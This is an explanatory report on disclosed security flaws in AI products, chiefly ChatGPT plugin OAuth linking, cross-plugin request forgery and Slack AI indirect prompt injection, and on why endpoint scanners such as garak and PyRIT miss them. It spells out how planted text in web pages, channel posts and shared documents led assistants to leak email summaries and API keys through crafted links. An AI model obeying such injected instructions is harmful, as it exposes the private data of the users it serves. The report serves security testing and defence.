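# Publicly disclosed AI product vulnerabilities that endpoint scanning would not have found

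## What an endpoint scan sends and what it can see

Since 2023, security researchers have published many flaws in products built on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants that reply to text with text. Some of these flaws let an outsider read a company's email, and others let one run commands on a programmer's computer. Over the same period, many companies have adopted automated tools that send a model or chatbot hostile prompts in bulk over the network and grade the responses. An endpoint scan is a run of such a tool against an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns responses, in this case the interface of the model or chatbot. These scans would have missed many of the published flaws, both because of how AI products work and because of how the scans work.

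### The model and the product around it

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, and nothing carries over to the next request unless the caller sends the earlier messages again. An office or coding assistant adds several parts. Accounts determine whose data a conversation may access. Retrieval fetches emails, messages or files and adds them to the model's input. The assistant usually also has tools, so certain model outputs cause other software to act, for instance to search the web, send a message or run a program. Some products have memory, which carries notes from one conversation into later ones. The client is the web page or app that displays the answer. If the answer contains an image link, the client may fetch the image, which sends a request to whatever server the link names.

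Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat, mostly in their own session, to get past a content rule or read the operator's hidden instructions, for example. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. They argue that retrieval blurs the line between instructions and data, so processing an untrusted document is close to running an untrusted program. An attacker using indirect injection doesn't need an account with the product, only a place to leave text that the product will later fetch.

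Many of these attacks aim at exfiltration, moving private data to a place the attacker can read. Greshake and colleagues described a mail assistant that reads an instruction in one email, looks up personal data and sends it out in another. They also noted that some products at the time did not apply their input filters to retrieved content.

### One scan from start to finish

The examples here are three free tools: garak from the chipmaker NVIDIA, PyRIT from Microsoft, and Giskard from a French company of the same name. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) counts garak and PyRIT among the most widely adopted tools for automated red teaming, which means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled their program on Nmap, which finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses.

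To run garak, a tester names a model or an address, supplies a key if the service requires one, and chooses probes, the test inputs that each try to elicit one kind of failure. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* currently lists more than 190 probes, covering failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), leaked training data, malware requests and recommendations of software packages that do not exist. The program sends each prompt five times by default because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. It can also paraphrase prompts or encode them in another alphabet before sending them.

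Detectors then grade the replies. The simplest detectors search for fixed strings, such as a phrase that a successful jailbreak produces. Others use a small classifier or a second language model as a judge. Finally, garak writes a log of every prompt and reply, a shorter log of the failures, and a summary page with each probe's failure rate.

With Giskard, the tester writes a plain description of the chatbot and what it must refuse to do, one language model writes attacks to suit that description, and another judges the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT supplies prompts, converters that rewrite them, connections to targets, and scorers. The tester assembles these into an attack. Microsoft's red team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations by 2024, according to *PyRIT* (2024).

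AVID (2026), the AI Vulnerability Database, published a scan result in February 2026 for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The probe came from garak's latent-injection family. It asks the model to summarise some facts about the Eiffel Tower, with an instruction hidden among them to disregard the rest and print a specific false sentence, such as one saying that the tower has been sold to Italy. The detector searches the reply for that sentence. Of 256 replies, 215 passed and 41 failed, a failure rate of 16%. If the replies are independent, sampling error alone gives a range of about 11.5% to 20.5%.

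That 16% is an average over all replies, and an attacker can retry. garak's *Reporting* gives the example of five prompts with five replies each. If each prompt succeeds in exactly one reply, the average is 20%, yet an attacker who sends any of the prompts five times succeeds. garak therefore now also prints the share of prompts that succeeded at least once.

The detector also introduces errors. If a reply quotes the planted sentence to warn the user about it, the reply contains the string and counts as a failure. Something similar happens in Microsoft's own demonstration of PyRIT, *Cross-domain Prompt Injection Attack (XPIA) via a website*. The tester uploads a web page that contains an instruction to talk like a space pirate, and a small agent fetches the page and reports what is on it. The agent soberly lists the page's contents, including the instruction, and mentions the styling. The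 scorer searches the answer for the words "space pirate", finds them, and records a successful attack.

### How often the detectors were wrong in 2024

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval (a Meta test suite that concentrates on insecure code) against Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They used about 5,000 attack prompts, labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand, and compared those labels with the scanners' verdicts.

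Garak had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at 37%. One of its results on Command R was a 23% attack success rate with a 26.4% margin of error. PyRIT, which used a language model as judge, was the most reliable of the four scanners. These figures exclude every reply whose outcome was ambiguous, so the real error rates are probably higher.

The scanners also disagreed widely about the same model. These are the jailbreak results for GPT-4o:

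| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

Much of that gap comes from differences in the tools' prompts, and only part from their detectors. A team that ran only Giskard would have reached very different conclusions about GPT-4o than a team that ran only garak.

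Most of the misjudged replies that Brokman and colleagues print are failures that the scanners missed. One Giskard rule treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, so it passed a reply stating that the model was willing to produce unethical content. A garak rule required a colon after a certain name and passed a reply that lacked it. PyRIT's judge identified harmful instructions in a reply but passed the reply because it also contained a refusal. Giskard also wrongly failed a good refusal, based on a made-up requirement that the chatbot offer a reporting mechanism.

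These findings describe software from the second half of 2024, and all three tools have changed since. Giskard has replaced the scan that Fujitsu tested. garak has moved from version 0.9 to 0.18, and its developers now score detectors against labelled data, although garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* says that some have not been scored yet. For an unscored detector, the confidence intervals in a garak report assume that it makes no errors.

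### What the tools cover in 2026

Attacks that build up over several messages are now standard in these scanners. Giskard includes Crescendo, which starts with harmless general questions and narrows towards a harmful goal, and GOAT, in which an attacking model adapts to each reply. garak has several multi-turn attacks, and PyRIT had them by the time of the Fujitsu study.

Endpoint scans can also test for indirect prompt injection. In the Eiffel Tower probe, one of garak's tests for it, the "document" is a passage inside the prompt that the scanner sends, so the test involves no mailbox, file store or retrieval step. The probe measures whether a model follows instructions in text that looks like data, but not whether a product would have fetched that text, whose permissions it would have used, or what it would have done next. PyRIT can go further because one of its targets can be a storage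 account that a later target reads, but in the demonstration above the tester had to supply the storage, the web page and the agent.

garak has a probe called agent_breaker for agents (assistants that take actions through tools), which is inactive by default. The probe takes a list of the agent's tools, or asks the agent for one, then writes attacks on each tool and improves them after every failure. Its detector gives the reply text to a judge model, which decides whether the attack succeeded. An agent that falsely claims to have deleted a file may therefore fail the test, while one that deletes the file without mentioning it may pass.

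PyRIT does not natively observe tool calls either, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026). If an agent answers that it will disable the firewall, PyRIT can score that sentence, but checking whether the firewall changed requires separate records from the agent's own software.

Microsoft has since built a separate framework, RAMPART, around this difficulty. *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes it as a tool for engineers who are still building an agent, and PyRIT as one for finding problems from outside once the system exists. A RAMPART test plants hostile content in a data source the agent reads, sends an innocent request such as a summary of some reports, and checks which tools the agent called. According to *XPIA*, Microsoft's manual page for this test, when the test setup exposes only the agent's replies and has recorded no tool calls, the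 framework changes a verdict of "safe" to "undetermined", because the agent "may have invoked tools the adapter cannot see". An ordinary endpoint scan also sees only the agent's replies, but it records a pass.

### Three kinds of test under one name

People use the word "scan" for tests of different things. A model API scan tests the bare model at the address where a supplier serves it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA as using garak this way, as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release". It gave NVIDIA no credit for garak under open-ended third-party red teaming, on the ground that a catalogue of known weaknesses is no substitute for experts who look for new ones. A model API scan does not reach the documents, accounts or tools of any product that later uses the model.

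A scan of a deployed chatbot goes to the product's own address, so the replies reflect the operator's instructions and filters, and any retrieval the test account triggers. garak can connect to such an address directly, while with Giskard the tester writes a short function that passes messages back and forth. This is the more informative of the two AI scans, but it still returns only what the product sends to one user. Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities* states that a clean run "is not a certificate".

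An ordinary web scanner like ZAP, also known as OWASP ZAP, instead crawls a website and sends malformed requests to find coding faults, such as one that lets the site's database execute input as a command. In its usual form, ZAP has no rule for deciding whether a model obeyed a planted instruction. But AI products are also websites, and some of their worst vulnerabilities are ordinary web flaws, as with Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. A company that has run any one of these tests can truthfully say it scanned its assistant, so it helps to ask which one it ran.

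### Four questions to put to each flaw

Whether an endpoint scan could have found a particular flaw comes down to four questions.

1. Could the scan supply the input? A scanner sends chat messages. It does not send the victim a calendar invitation.
2. Could it create the precondition? The flaw may need a second user, a mailbox with something private in it, a logged-in browser or a project folder on a programmer's disk.
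3. Could it observe the effect? The damage may appear only in the log of the attacker's server, or in a file that has changed.
4. Would its detector call the effect a failure? A reply with a harmless-looking link in it may pass every rule the scanner has.

A flaw is out of reach when the scan could not supply the input or create the precondition. It is unrecognised when the scan could have triggered it but would have missed the effect or graded it a pass. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email to the victim, is out of reach because the scan could not supply that input. A tester could paste the text of such an email into the chat, but that is a different experiment, since a product may handle typed and retrieved text differently. Whether a flaw goes unrecognised depends on the scanner's detectors, which change over time. garak has long had a probe for covert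 requests to send a conversation to an outside server, so it is less likely to miss a link that does this than a scanner that grades only for offensive language.

Scanning tools can be extended. Any Python function can be a garak target, so a tester could write one that sends an email, waits for the assistant to index it, asks a question and reads the server log. That would be good testing, but the tester would have supplied the access (the accounts and permissions), the environment (the mailbox and the second user) and the instrumentation (the log), which the finders of these flaws had to assemble by hand. The four questions therefore assume a scanner much as it ships, with an address, a key and at most one ordinary test account.

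A scan is harder to classify when it finds a weakness that a flaw depends on. In this report, finding such a weakness does not count as finding the flaw. The Kimi result, for example, shows that the model sometimes obeys instructions buried in a document, and most indirect attacks on AI products depend on a weakness like that. A careful operator would take the result as a warning, but it does not identify a route by which an email could cause private files to leave the company, and the vendor has to close that route.

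Finders report what they did, but rarely whether anyone had already scanned the same product, so "would not have found" is nearly always a judgement about a hypothetical scan. That judgement is firm where the input was an email or a file on a disk. It is much weaker where the result would have depended on the detector, because different probes or a different version of the detector's rules could have changed the answer.

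## Account linking in ChatGPT plugins and GPT actions

In 2023, outside developers connected their services to ChatGPT through plugins. A plugin might search for flights, read a web page or answer questions about a programmer's code, and the model called it when a user's request seemed to need it. Some plugins also acted on the user's account at another service, such as Gmail or GitHub, after the user linked that account to their ChatGPT account. Researchers found several flaws in this linking, which happens in the browser before the user has asked the plugin anything.

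Plugins lasted about a year. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that any developer can publish and that connect to outside services through "actions". *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum, gave 19 March 2024 as the end of new plugin installations and 9 April as the end of existing plugin conversations. OpenAI is now retiring GPTs too, and its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* sets 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise customers. OpenAI also calls the successor to GPTs "plugins", but these are bundles of instructions, reference files and connected apps, and have little in common with the 2023 product.

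### How OAuth links two accounts

Plugins and actions both link accounts through OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one service act on their account at another without sharing a password. Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (2025), describe the usual sequence. With ChatGPT as the platform, it runs like this:

1. The user chooses a plugin. ChatGPT generates a state value, a string that nobody else should be able to guess, and ties it to that user's session.
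2. ChatGPT sends the user's browser to the outside service's authorization page. The link carries the state value and a redirect address, the ChatGPT page to which the service should return the browser afterwards.
3. The user logs in to the service and approves the connection.
4. The service sends the browser to the redirect address and attaches the state value and a code, a temporary secret that represents the approval.
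5. ChatGPT's servers exchange the code for an access token in a direct request to the service. They store the token with the user's ChatGPT account and use it from then on.

The sequence is safe only if the service and the platform each make a check. Before issuing a code, the service must confirm that the platform registered the redirect address, because the code goes to that address. When the browser returns, the platform must confirm that the state value is the one it issued to this user. Without this second check, an attacker can complete the first steps with their own account and trick someone else's browser into finishing. The language model takes no part in the five steps, so a scanner that sends chat messages tests neither check.

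### What Salt Labs found

*Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) reports one flaw in ChatGPT itself and two kinds of flaw in plugins. Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, published it. Salt Security sells protection for software interfaces.

The flaw in ChatGPT was on the page where the browser returns with the code. ChatGPT used a state value, but it wasn't random and an attacker could guess it, so there was no way to verify who had started the installation. An attacker could write a malicious plugin, obtain a code for it, and send a victim a link to the genuine ChatGPT site containing that code. One click installed the plugin on the victim's account without any confirmation. The plugin could then instruct ChatGPT to forward almost everything the victim typed. Testing for this flaw requires a plugin the tester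 controls and a second user to open the link. An endpoint scan has neither, so it could not have found the flaw.

An attacker could exploit a flaw in PluginLab, a framework for building ChatGPT plugins, without the victim clicking anything. One plugin built with it, AskTheCode, answered questions about a user's GitHub repositories and kept an account for each user that held their GitHub credentials. During installation, the browser asked a PluginLab address for a code that would give ChatGPT access to that account. The request named the user by a member identifier, but PluginLab did not check that the request came from that user, so anyone who substituted another person's identifier received a code for that person's account. Each identifier was a hash of the user's email address, which anyone who knew the address could compute. Dozens of other plugins built with PluginLab had the same flaw.

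Once the attacker has the code, they give it to ChatGPT in a chat message and ask, for example, for a list of private repositories. The request is ordinary, and the plugin answers it correctly for the account that the code opened. A scanner that sent the same message from its own account would get back its own repositories and have nothing to report. To find the flaw, a tester has to intercept the browser's request, change the identifier, and know whose repositories should appear.

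Charts by Kesem AI, another plugin, did not check the redirect address. An attacker could send a victim a link to the plugin's real login page with the attacker's server as the redirect address, and when the victim followed it, the page sent the victim's code to that server. Carmel found the same flaw in other plugins. Some others checked only the domain, so an attacker could still send the code to the return page of a malicious plugin on the same ChatGPT domain. The redirect flaw is probably the easiest of those Salt reported to test for from outside. One account and one altered link are enough, but the link goes to the plugin's login page, not to the chatbot.

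Salt discovered the ChatGPT flaw on 25 June 2023 and reported it to OpenAI on 10 July. It reported the others to PluginLab and Kesem AI that September and published its findings on 13 March 2024, after all three companies had fixed the flaws in their products. PluginLab said its investigation found no compromised user data, and TechTarget reported that Salt's researchers had seen no evidence of exploitation.

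Carmel credits OpenAI with solving many of these problems in GPTs, partly through a warning each time ChatGPT sends data to an outside company, but adds that Salt had already found a vulnerability in several third-party GPTs. Account linking itself changed little. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, to let an action use people's accounts, a developer supplies a client identifier, a client secret, and the service's authorization and token addresses, and the GPT editor provides the return address. Whoever built the service still decides whether it verifies that address.

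### Cross-plugin request forgery

Even when an account is linked correctly, anything that can steer ChatGPT can use the token ChatGPT holds for that account. In 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search in the Expedia plugin without the user asking for one. Rehberger then looked for a more powerful plugin and found Zapier's, which could read a user's email and files once the user had linked them.

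Rehberger's blog post *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes the attack that followed. The victim asks ChatGPT to read a web page through a browsing plugin such as WebPilot. Instructions on the page make the model fetch the latest email through Zapier, summarise it in 20 words, and add the summary to a web address at the attacker's server. The model then has the browsing plugin open that address, which sends the summary to the attacker. Rehberger called this cross-plugin request forgery, after the older web attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in. The software developer Simon Willison shared the demonstration on 19 May 2023 under the heading *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, and described it as the first working example he had seen of an injection attack that took private data through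 ChatGPT plugins.

The comparison with the web attack understates the danger in one respect. A forged browser request can usually change something on the other site, but the attacker doesn't see the response. In ChatGPT, the response goes into the conversation, and the same injected instructions can make ChatGPT send it to the attacker. Rehberger pointed out in a later post that this puts read-only plugins at risk too.

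Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm each action while logged in. Without the login, injected text could have told ChatGPT to open the confirmation link. OpenAI added a rule that plugins must ask the user before taking an action, but Rehberger doubted that anyone was enforcing it. At the time of *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, ChatGPT had 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth. Rehberger tried a few of those 51 and found more that were open to the same attack. One was Chat with Code, which a web page could use to make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about these issues at least four times, with little response.

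A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue (a public or private note attached to a code project) without being asked, in a conversation with Chat with Code and a link-reading plugin switched on. According to *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, the story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code because it didn't ask users to confirm.

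Unlike the Salt flaws, this one involves the model, so an endpoint scan comes closer to finding it. A probe like garak's Eiffel Tower test could have revealed the underlying weakness, but the theft also required two enabled plugins, a linked mailbox and a hostile web page, and an ordinary scan supplies none of these. The Reddit case is less clear. A scan on an account with those two plugins enabled might have triggered the same behaviour by chance, but it would have caught the problem only if its detectors counted an unrequested GitHub issue as a failure.

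### Attacks between apps on one platform

The plugin attacks so far exploit a missing or weak check, or a model that follows instructions in untrusted text. Luo and colleagues studied what happens when an integration platform makes both standard OAuth checks but one of its many apps is malicious. Integration platforms connect to many outside apps and act in them for the user. They include workflow automation services, voice assistants, smart-home systems and assistants built on language models.

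Such platforms reverse the usual trust relationship. When a little-known website offers "Sign in with Google", the website requests access, and Google runs the authorization page and issues the codes. On an integration platform, the well-known company requests access, and any developer who lists an app supplies the page that issues the codes. The platform also has to track which app each linking attempt belongs to, because the code doesn't identify its issuer. Many platforms recorded the app in the state value or in the redirect address and did not compare the two.

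A platform that uses the state value to identify which app issued a code is vulnerable to cross-app OAuth account takeover (COAT). The victim starts to link the attacker's app. That app's authorization page redirects the browser to the authorization page of an honest app, such as Dropbox, but keeps the original state value. The request looks normal, so Dropbox issues a code for the victim's files. The platform uses the state value to match the code to the attacker's app and sends it to the attacker's server. The attacker then uses the code to link the victim's Dropbox account to the attacker's account on the platform.

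Cross-app OAuth request forgery (CORF) affects platforms that identify an app by its redirect address. The attacker first obtains a code for their own account at an honest app, such as Dropbox. When the victim tries to link the attacker's app, the malicious page sends the browser to the honest app's redirect address with the attacker's code. This connects the victim's platform account to the attacker's Dropbox, and the attacker can read whatever the victim saves there. The attack resembles Salt's attack on ChatGPT's installation page, but the random state value that Carmel recommends would not prevent it, because the state value that the platform checks is genuine.

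Luo and colleagues describe an unnamed language-model platform that they say has 180 million weekly users. It issued no state value when they first contacted it. Its engineers added one, but the platform was still vulnerable to CORF, and further contact led to a second fix.

Luo and colleagues propose giving each app a unique identifier, putting it in both places, and refusing to continue when the two differ. Zapier and the automation service IFTTT, the only two of the 18 platforms in the study that proved secure, already did something similar. Of the other 16, which included all eight virtual assistants and all four smart-home systems, 11 were open to COAT and 5 to CORF. On nine platforms, the attack took a single click on a link, and the attacker didn't have to get the malicious app listed.

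Microsoft Power Automate, a workflow tool, was the worst case. One click by anyone with an active Microsoft login could give an attacker that person's Outlook email or the passwords and keys in their company's Azure cloud storage, even if the victim had never used Power Automate. Microsoft identified the flaw as CVE-2023-36019, with a CVSS score of 9.6 out of 10. By November 2024, nine of the 16 affected platforms had patched, three of them only by adding a consent screen.

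### How COVScan tested the linking

Luo and colleagues found these flaws using only access available to any customer. Their tool, COVScan, needs neither source code nor a malicious app. A person logs in to the platform, picks two ordinary apps from its marketplace, and goes through account linking for each while COVScan reads and alters the browser's traffic. For phone-only platforms, a second version does the same through a traffic proxy.

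COVScan tests each platform in at most three linking attempts. It first compares the redirect addresses for app A and app B. If they are identical, the platform can only be relying on the state value, and it is vulnerable to COAT. If they differ, COVScan starts linking app A but replaces A's identifier in the redirect address with B's. If the linking succeeds, the platform has ignored the address and used the state value, so it is also vulnerable to COAT. If the linking fails, the platform may have detected the mismatch, or it may have sent A's code to B, which rejected it. To distinguish these cases, COVScan repeats the attempt with B's code swapped in as well. If the linking now succeeds, the platform is relying on the redirect address and is vulnerable to CORF. If it fails, the platform has a check in place.

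COVScan's detectors are crude. It decides whether a linking attempt failed by searching up to three responses for words such as "error" or "invalid", the same method as garak's string rules, with the same weakness. Even so, its verdicts matched manual attacks on all 15 platforms where Luo and colleagues could compare them. The other three had fixed the flaw before the tool existed. The researchers refined the word list from what they observed, probably on some of the same platforms, so the tool may not match manual attacks as well elsewhere. They also read the code of four open-source automation platforms and found the defence missing in all four, which agreed with their outside tests.

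The researchers built malicious test apps only afterwards, to prove the attacks. They used two platform accounts where a platform allowed private sharing of apps, and published nothing in any marketplace. So an outsider can find COAT and CORF with COVScan, a partly automated black-box tool that uses only what the platform sends to a user. Unlike an endpoint scan, COVScan sends altered browser requests during linking and never sends a prompt. It looks only for confusion between apps, so it would not have caught PluginLab's failure to check who was asking for a code.

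### Connectors for AI agents in 2026

The same problems now affect the services that AI agents use to reach outside accounts. *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that reverses the roles of attacker and victim. The attacker starts linking a service such as Dropbox to their own account in an agent application, stops halfway, and sends the victim the resulting authorization link. If the victim has approved the connection before, clicking the link may complete the process without asking them again, which gives the attacker's agent access to the victim's Dropbox.

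The researchers found 40 vendors vulnerable to this attack. Eight providers of AI agent infrastructure also had flaws that let one customer's malicious agent steal codes meant for another customer's agent. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore was vulnerable to both attacks, and Amazon has since fixed it.

PKCE, a common OAuth protection, does not help against any of these attacks. It ties the exchange of a code to the request that began the linking, but the platform must still check which user and which app the linking belongs to. OpenAI's *Authentication*, its current guide for developers who connect services to ChatGPT, lists PKCE among the methods its clients use, but this doesn't show whether the platform makes those other checks. The IETF, which maintains OAuth, is still updating its security guidance, and its *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026) is an unfinished draft dated July 2026.

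For the 2026 study, the group also built a second scanner, OASIS, which analyzes the code of published Android apps without contacting the service. It checks whether the app handles the browser's return after linking, and treats an app that leaves this to a remote server as vulnerable. Of 27 apps whose account linking the researchers had verified, OASIS correctly flagged 20 as vulnerable, correctly cleared 4, and missed 3 vulnerable ones.

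## Slack AI and the need for two accounts

The account-linking flaws mostly arose because a service or platform failed to check who was making a request. Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, did check, but one member of a workspace could still obtain another member's secrets. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described the attack in August 2024. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI features in software its customers buy from other companies.

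Slack AI answers questions in ordinary language from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. At the time it was a paid add-on, according to Slack's *Privacy Principles*. Slack's *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private* explains that Slack AI fetches messages with the permissions of the person asking, using the same code as ordinary search, so it retrieves nothing that person could not have found by searching. Only that person sees the answer.

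Both rules govern reading, and neither limits who may write the text that the model reads. A Slack workspace has private channels, which only their members can open, and public channels, which everyone in the workspace can search and read without joining. Slack AI drew on both, so any colleague could post a message in a public channel, and Slack AI might fetch it while answering somebody else.

### From a private channel to the attacker's log

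PromptArmor demonstrated the attack with an API key, a secret string that lets a program use another service. The victim keeps the key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who cannot open that channel, creates a public channel with no other members and posts one message there. The message looks like an entry about the same key. It contains instructions for the model to answer with an error notice and a link for logging in again, and to replace a dummy word in the link's address with the real key, which the attacker doesn't know.

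Then the victim asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI retrieves the victim's own note and the attacker's post, and both go into the model's input. The model follows the instructions in the post and shows the victim an error message with a link to reauthenticate. The link's address contains the key. Nothing has left Slack at this point. If the victim clicks, the browser requests that address, and the attacker reads the key in the receiving server's log.

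Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer. This answer had one citation, to the victim's private channel, so a victim who checked the source would have found their own note. The attacker's post was also missing from the first page of search results.

In a second demonstration, the attacker's post targeted requests about a particular colleague, such as one to summarise a manager's messages, and Slack AI answered with a phishing link. This time the citation did lead to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random, but two published answers are too few to show how often Slack AI failed to cite the attacker's channel.

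PromptArmor also suggested that an attacker could steal secrets without naming them, because the victim's search had brought up other messages about API keys. The published test didn't demonstrate this. Its planted message named the key that the victim would ask for, so the attacker had to guess what the victim would ask about but didn't need to know the key itself.

### What one account cannot show

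None of these steps takes source code or administrator rights. They take a workspace with the paid feature, an attacker's account, a victim's account with a private channel, a question typed by the victim that brings up the planted message, a click, and a web server whose log the tester can read. The two accounts matter because they can see different things:

| | Victim | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
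| Private channel with the key | Can read | Cannot open |
| Attacker's public channel | Can search without joining | Can read and write |
| Slack AI's answer | Can read | Cannot see |
| Log of the server behind the link | Cannot see | Can read |

The attack moves the key from a place only the victim can read to one only the attacker can read. If one tester owns both channels and the server, the key never reaches anyone else.

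An endpoint scan with one login is in a similar position. When it asks for an API key and gets one, the product has leaked the key unless the login belongs to the key's owner, but the reply may be word for word the same in either case. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft make this argument about assistants in general in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025). They point out that an honest and a malicious prompt may request the same information, and that the difference is who is asking. They also criticize output filters because the filters lack information about what the eventual recipient is allowed to see. A scanner's detector has the same limitation unless someone gives it a record of who owns which data.

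An ordinary scan therefore could not have found the Slack AI flaw, with one partial exception, because it could supply neither the channel post nor the second user. If a colleague had already planted the message and the scan happened to ask the right question, the reply would have contained a link to an unfamiliar server with a key in its address, and a detector for such links could have caught it from one account. The tester would still not have known who wrote the instruction, and the citation might have pointed to the tester's own channel.

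Testers of ordinary websites have long used two accounts. The PluginLab flaw, which let anyone substitute another user's identifier, is a type of flaw called an insecure direct object reference. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from American and Australian security agencies, describes these flaws as requests that name another valid user and succeed because the site doesn't check them properly. *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)*, from the web-security foundation OWASP, recommends testing with "at least two (often more) users" who own different things. A tester who controls both accounts doesn't have to guess what the other user's data is called.

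The same method can be automated for AI retrieval. *Securing the Agent* (2026) sets up three fictional tenants (groups whose data must stay separate) for finance, engineering and legal, each with its own credentials and 100 documents. The test sends 300 queries that the user is entitled to make and 300 that cross a tenant boundary, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. It then counts how many of the cross-boundary queries return at least one passage from a document the user may not see. The tester knows in advance who owns each document, so nobody has to judge whether a reply sounds like a leak.

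Slack AI would probably have done well on those 300 crossing queries, since it fetched messages with the asker's own permissions. In PromptArmor's attack, it retrieved only content the victim was allowed to read. To find the flaw, a tester has to write something from one account and then ask Slack AI a question from another. A test in which two accounts only ask for each other's documents would miss it.

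Bhatt and colleagues' remedy has a similar difficulty. They propose that an assistant use only content that everyone involved in the interaction may read. In an email reply to Bob, this clearly means the assistant should include nothing that Bob may not see. In Slack AI, however, only the person asking reads the answer, so the rule would stop the attack only if it also counted the author of each retrieved message as a participant. Slack AI could then never combine a user's private notes with a colleague's public post, and combining them is much of the reason for buying a workplace search assistant.

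### The dispute with Slack

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. After another exchange on 16 August, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said the citation in the first video showed that the information the user asked for was in a public channel. Because any member of a workspace can search public channels, Slack called this "intended behavior."

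Slack's description of public channels was correct, and PromptArmor had said the same. But Slack was defending the victim's access to the attacker's channel, while PromptArmor was complaining that a key from a private channel could reach someone outside it. A recording of the victim's screen is weak evidence of an attack because it shows a user asking for their own key and receiving an answer that contains it. The evidence is in the membership of the two channels and the server's log.

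PromptArmor and Slack may also have been talking about different demonstrations. PromptArmor's report doesn't identify the attack in the first video, but Slack's remark about the citation fits the phishing example better than the stolen key example. In the phishing example the citation led to the attacker's channel, while in the stolen key example it led to the private one. PromptArmor later clarified in its post that the attacker is not in the private channel and that the victim need not be in the public one. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, called the attack "a little hard to follow", but took Slack's reply as a sign that the company did not yet understand how serious the problem was.

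PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In its notice of 21 August, Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account in the same workspace could, in "very limited and specific circumstances", phish users for certain data. It had no evidence of unauthorized access. In a statement in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, Slack referred to tricking another user "into sharing sensitive data". Slack AI had already written the secret into the link, so the victim only had to click it, rather than type the secret into a fake page as in ordinary phishing.

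Slack's notice mentions a researcher's blog post of 20 August but doesn't name PromptArmor or explain what the patch changed. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, the company did not directly confirm that it had patched PromptArmor's issue. Slack's current help page, *Security for AI features in Slack*, lists URL filtering against phishing and measures to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Slack also promises there that its AI features use only data the member can access, which was already true during the attack.

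### The file route that PromptArmor did not test

On 14 August, the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began using uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents. PromptArmor warned that an attacker might no longer need to be in Slack. An employee could download a PDF with instructions hidden in white text and upload it to the workspace, and Slack AI might follow those instructions as it had followed the ones in the planted message.

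PromptArmor had finished testing before the change, so this was an inference, which it rated "highly likely". The inference is reasonable because the model had already followed instructions in retrieved messages, but Slack may process files differently, and nobody had shown the attack working. Whether it works matters because Slack had described the flaw as limited to attackers with an account in the workspace. SC Media asked a representative of Salesforce, Slack's owner, about the file route but got no response.

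### The same pattern in other workplace assistants

Later disclosures show the same pattern in products from Google and Atlassian, the maker of the Jira issue tracker and the Confluence document system. Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of assistant tools for companies, could search an organisation's email, calendars and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the security company Noma Security found in June 2025 that an attacker could share a document containing hidden instructions and wait for an employee to run a routine search. The assistant would then search everything it was authorised to access for sensitive terms and put the results into the address of an image. The browser loaded the image automatically, so the attack needed no click. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval system,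 and Noma published the details that December.

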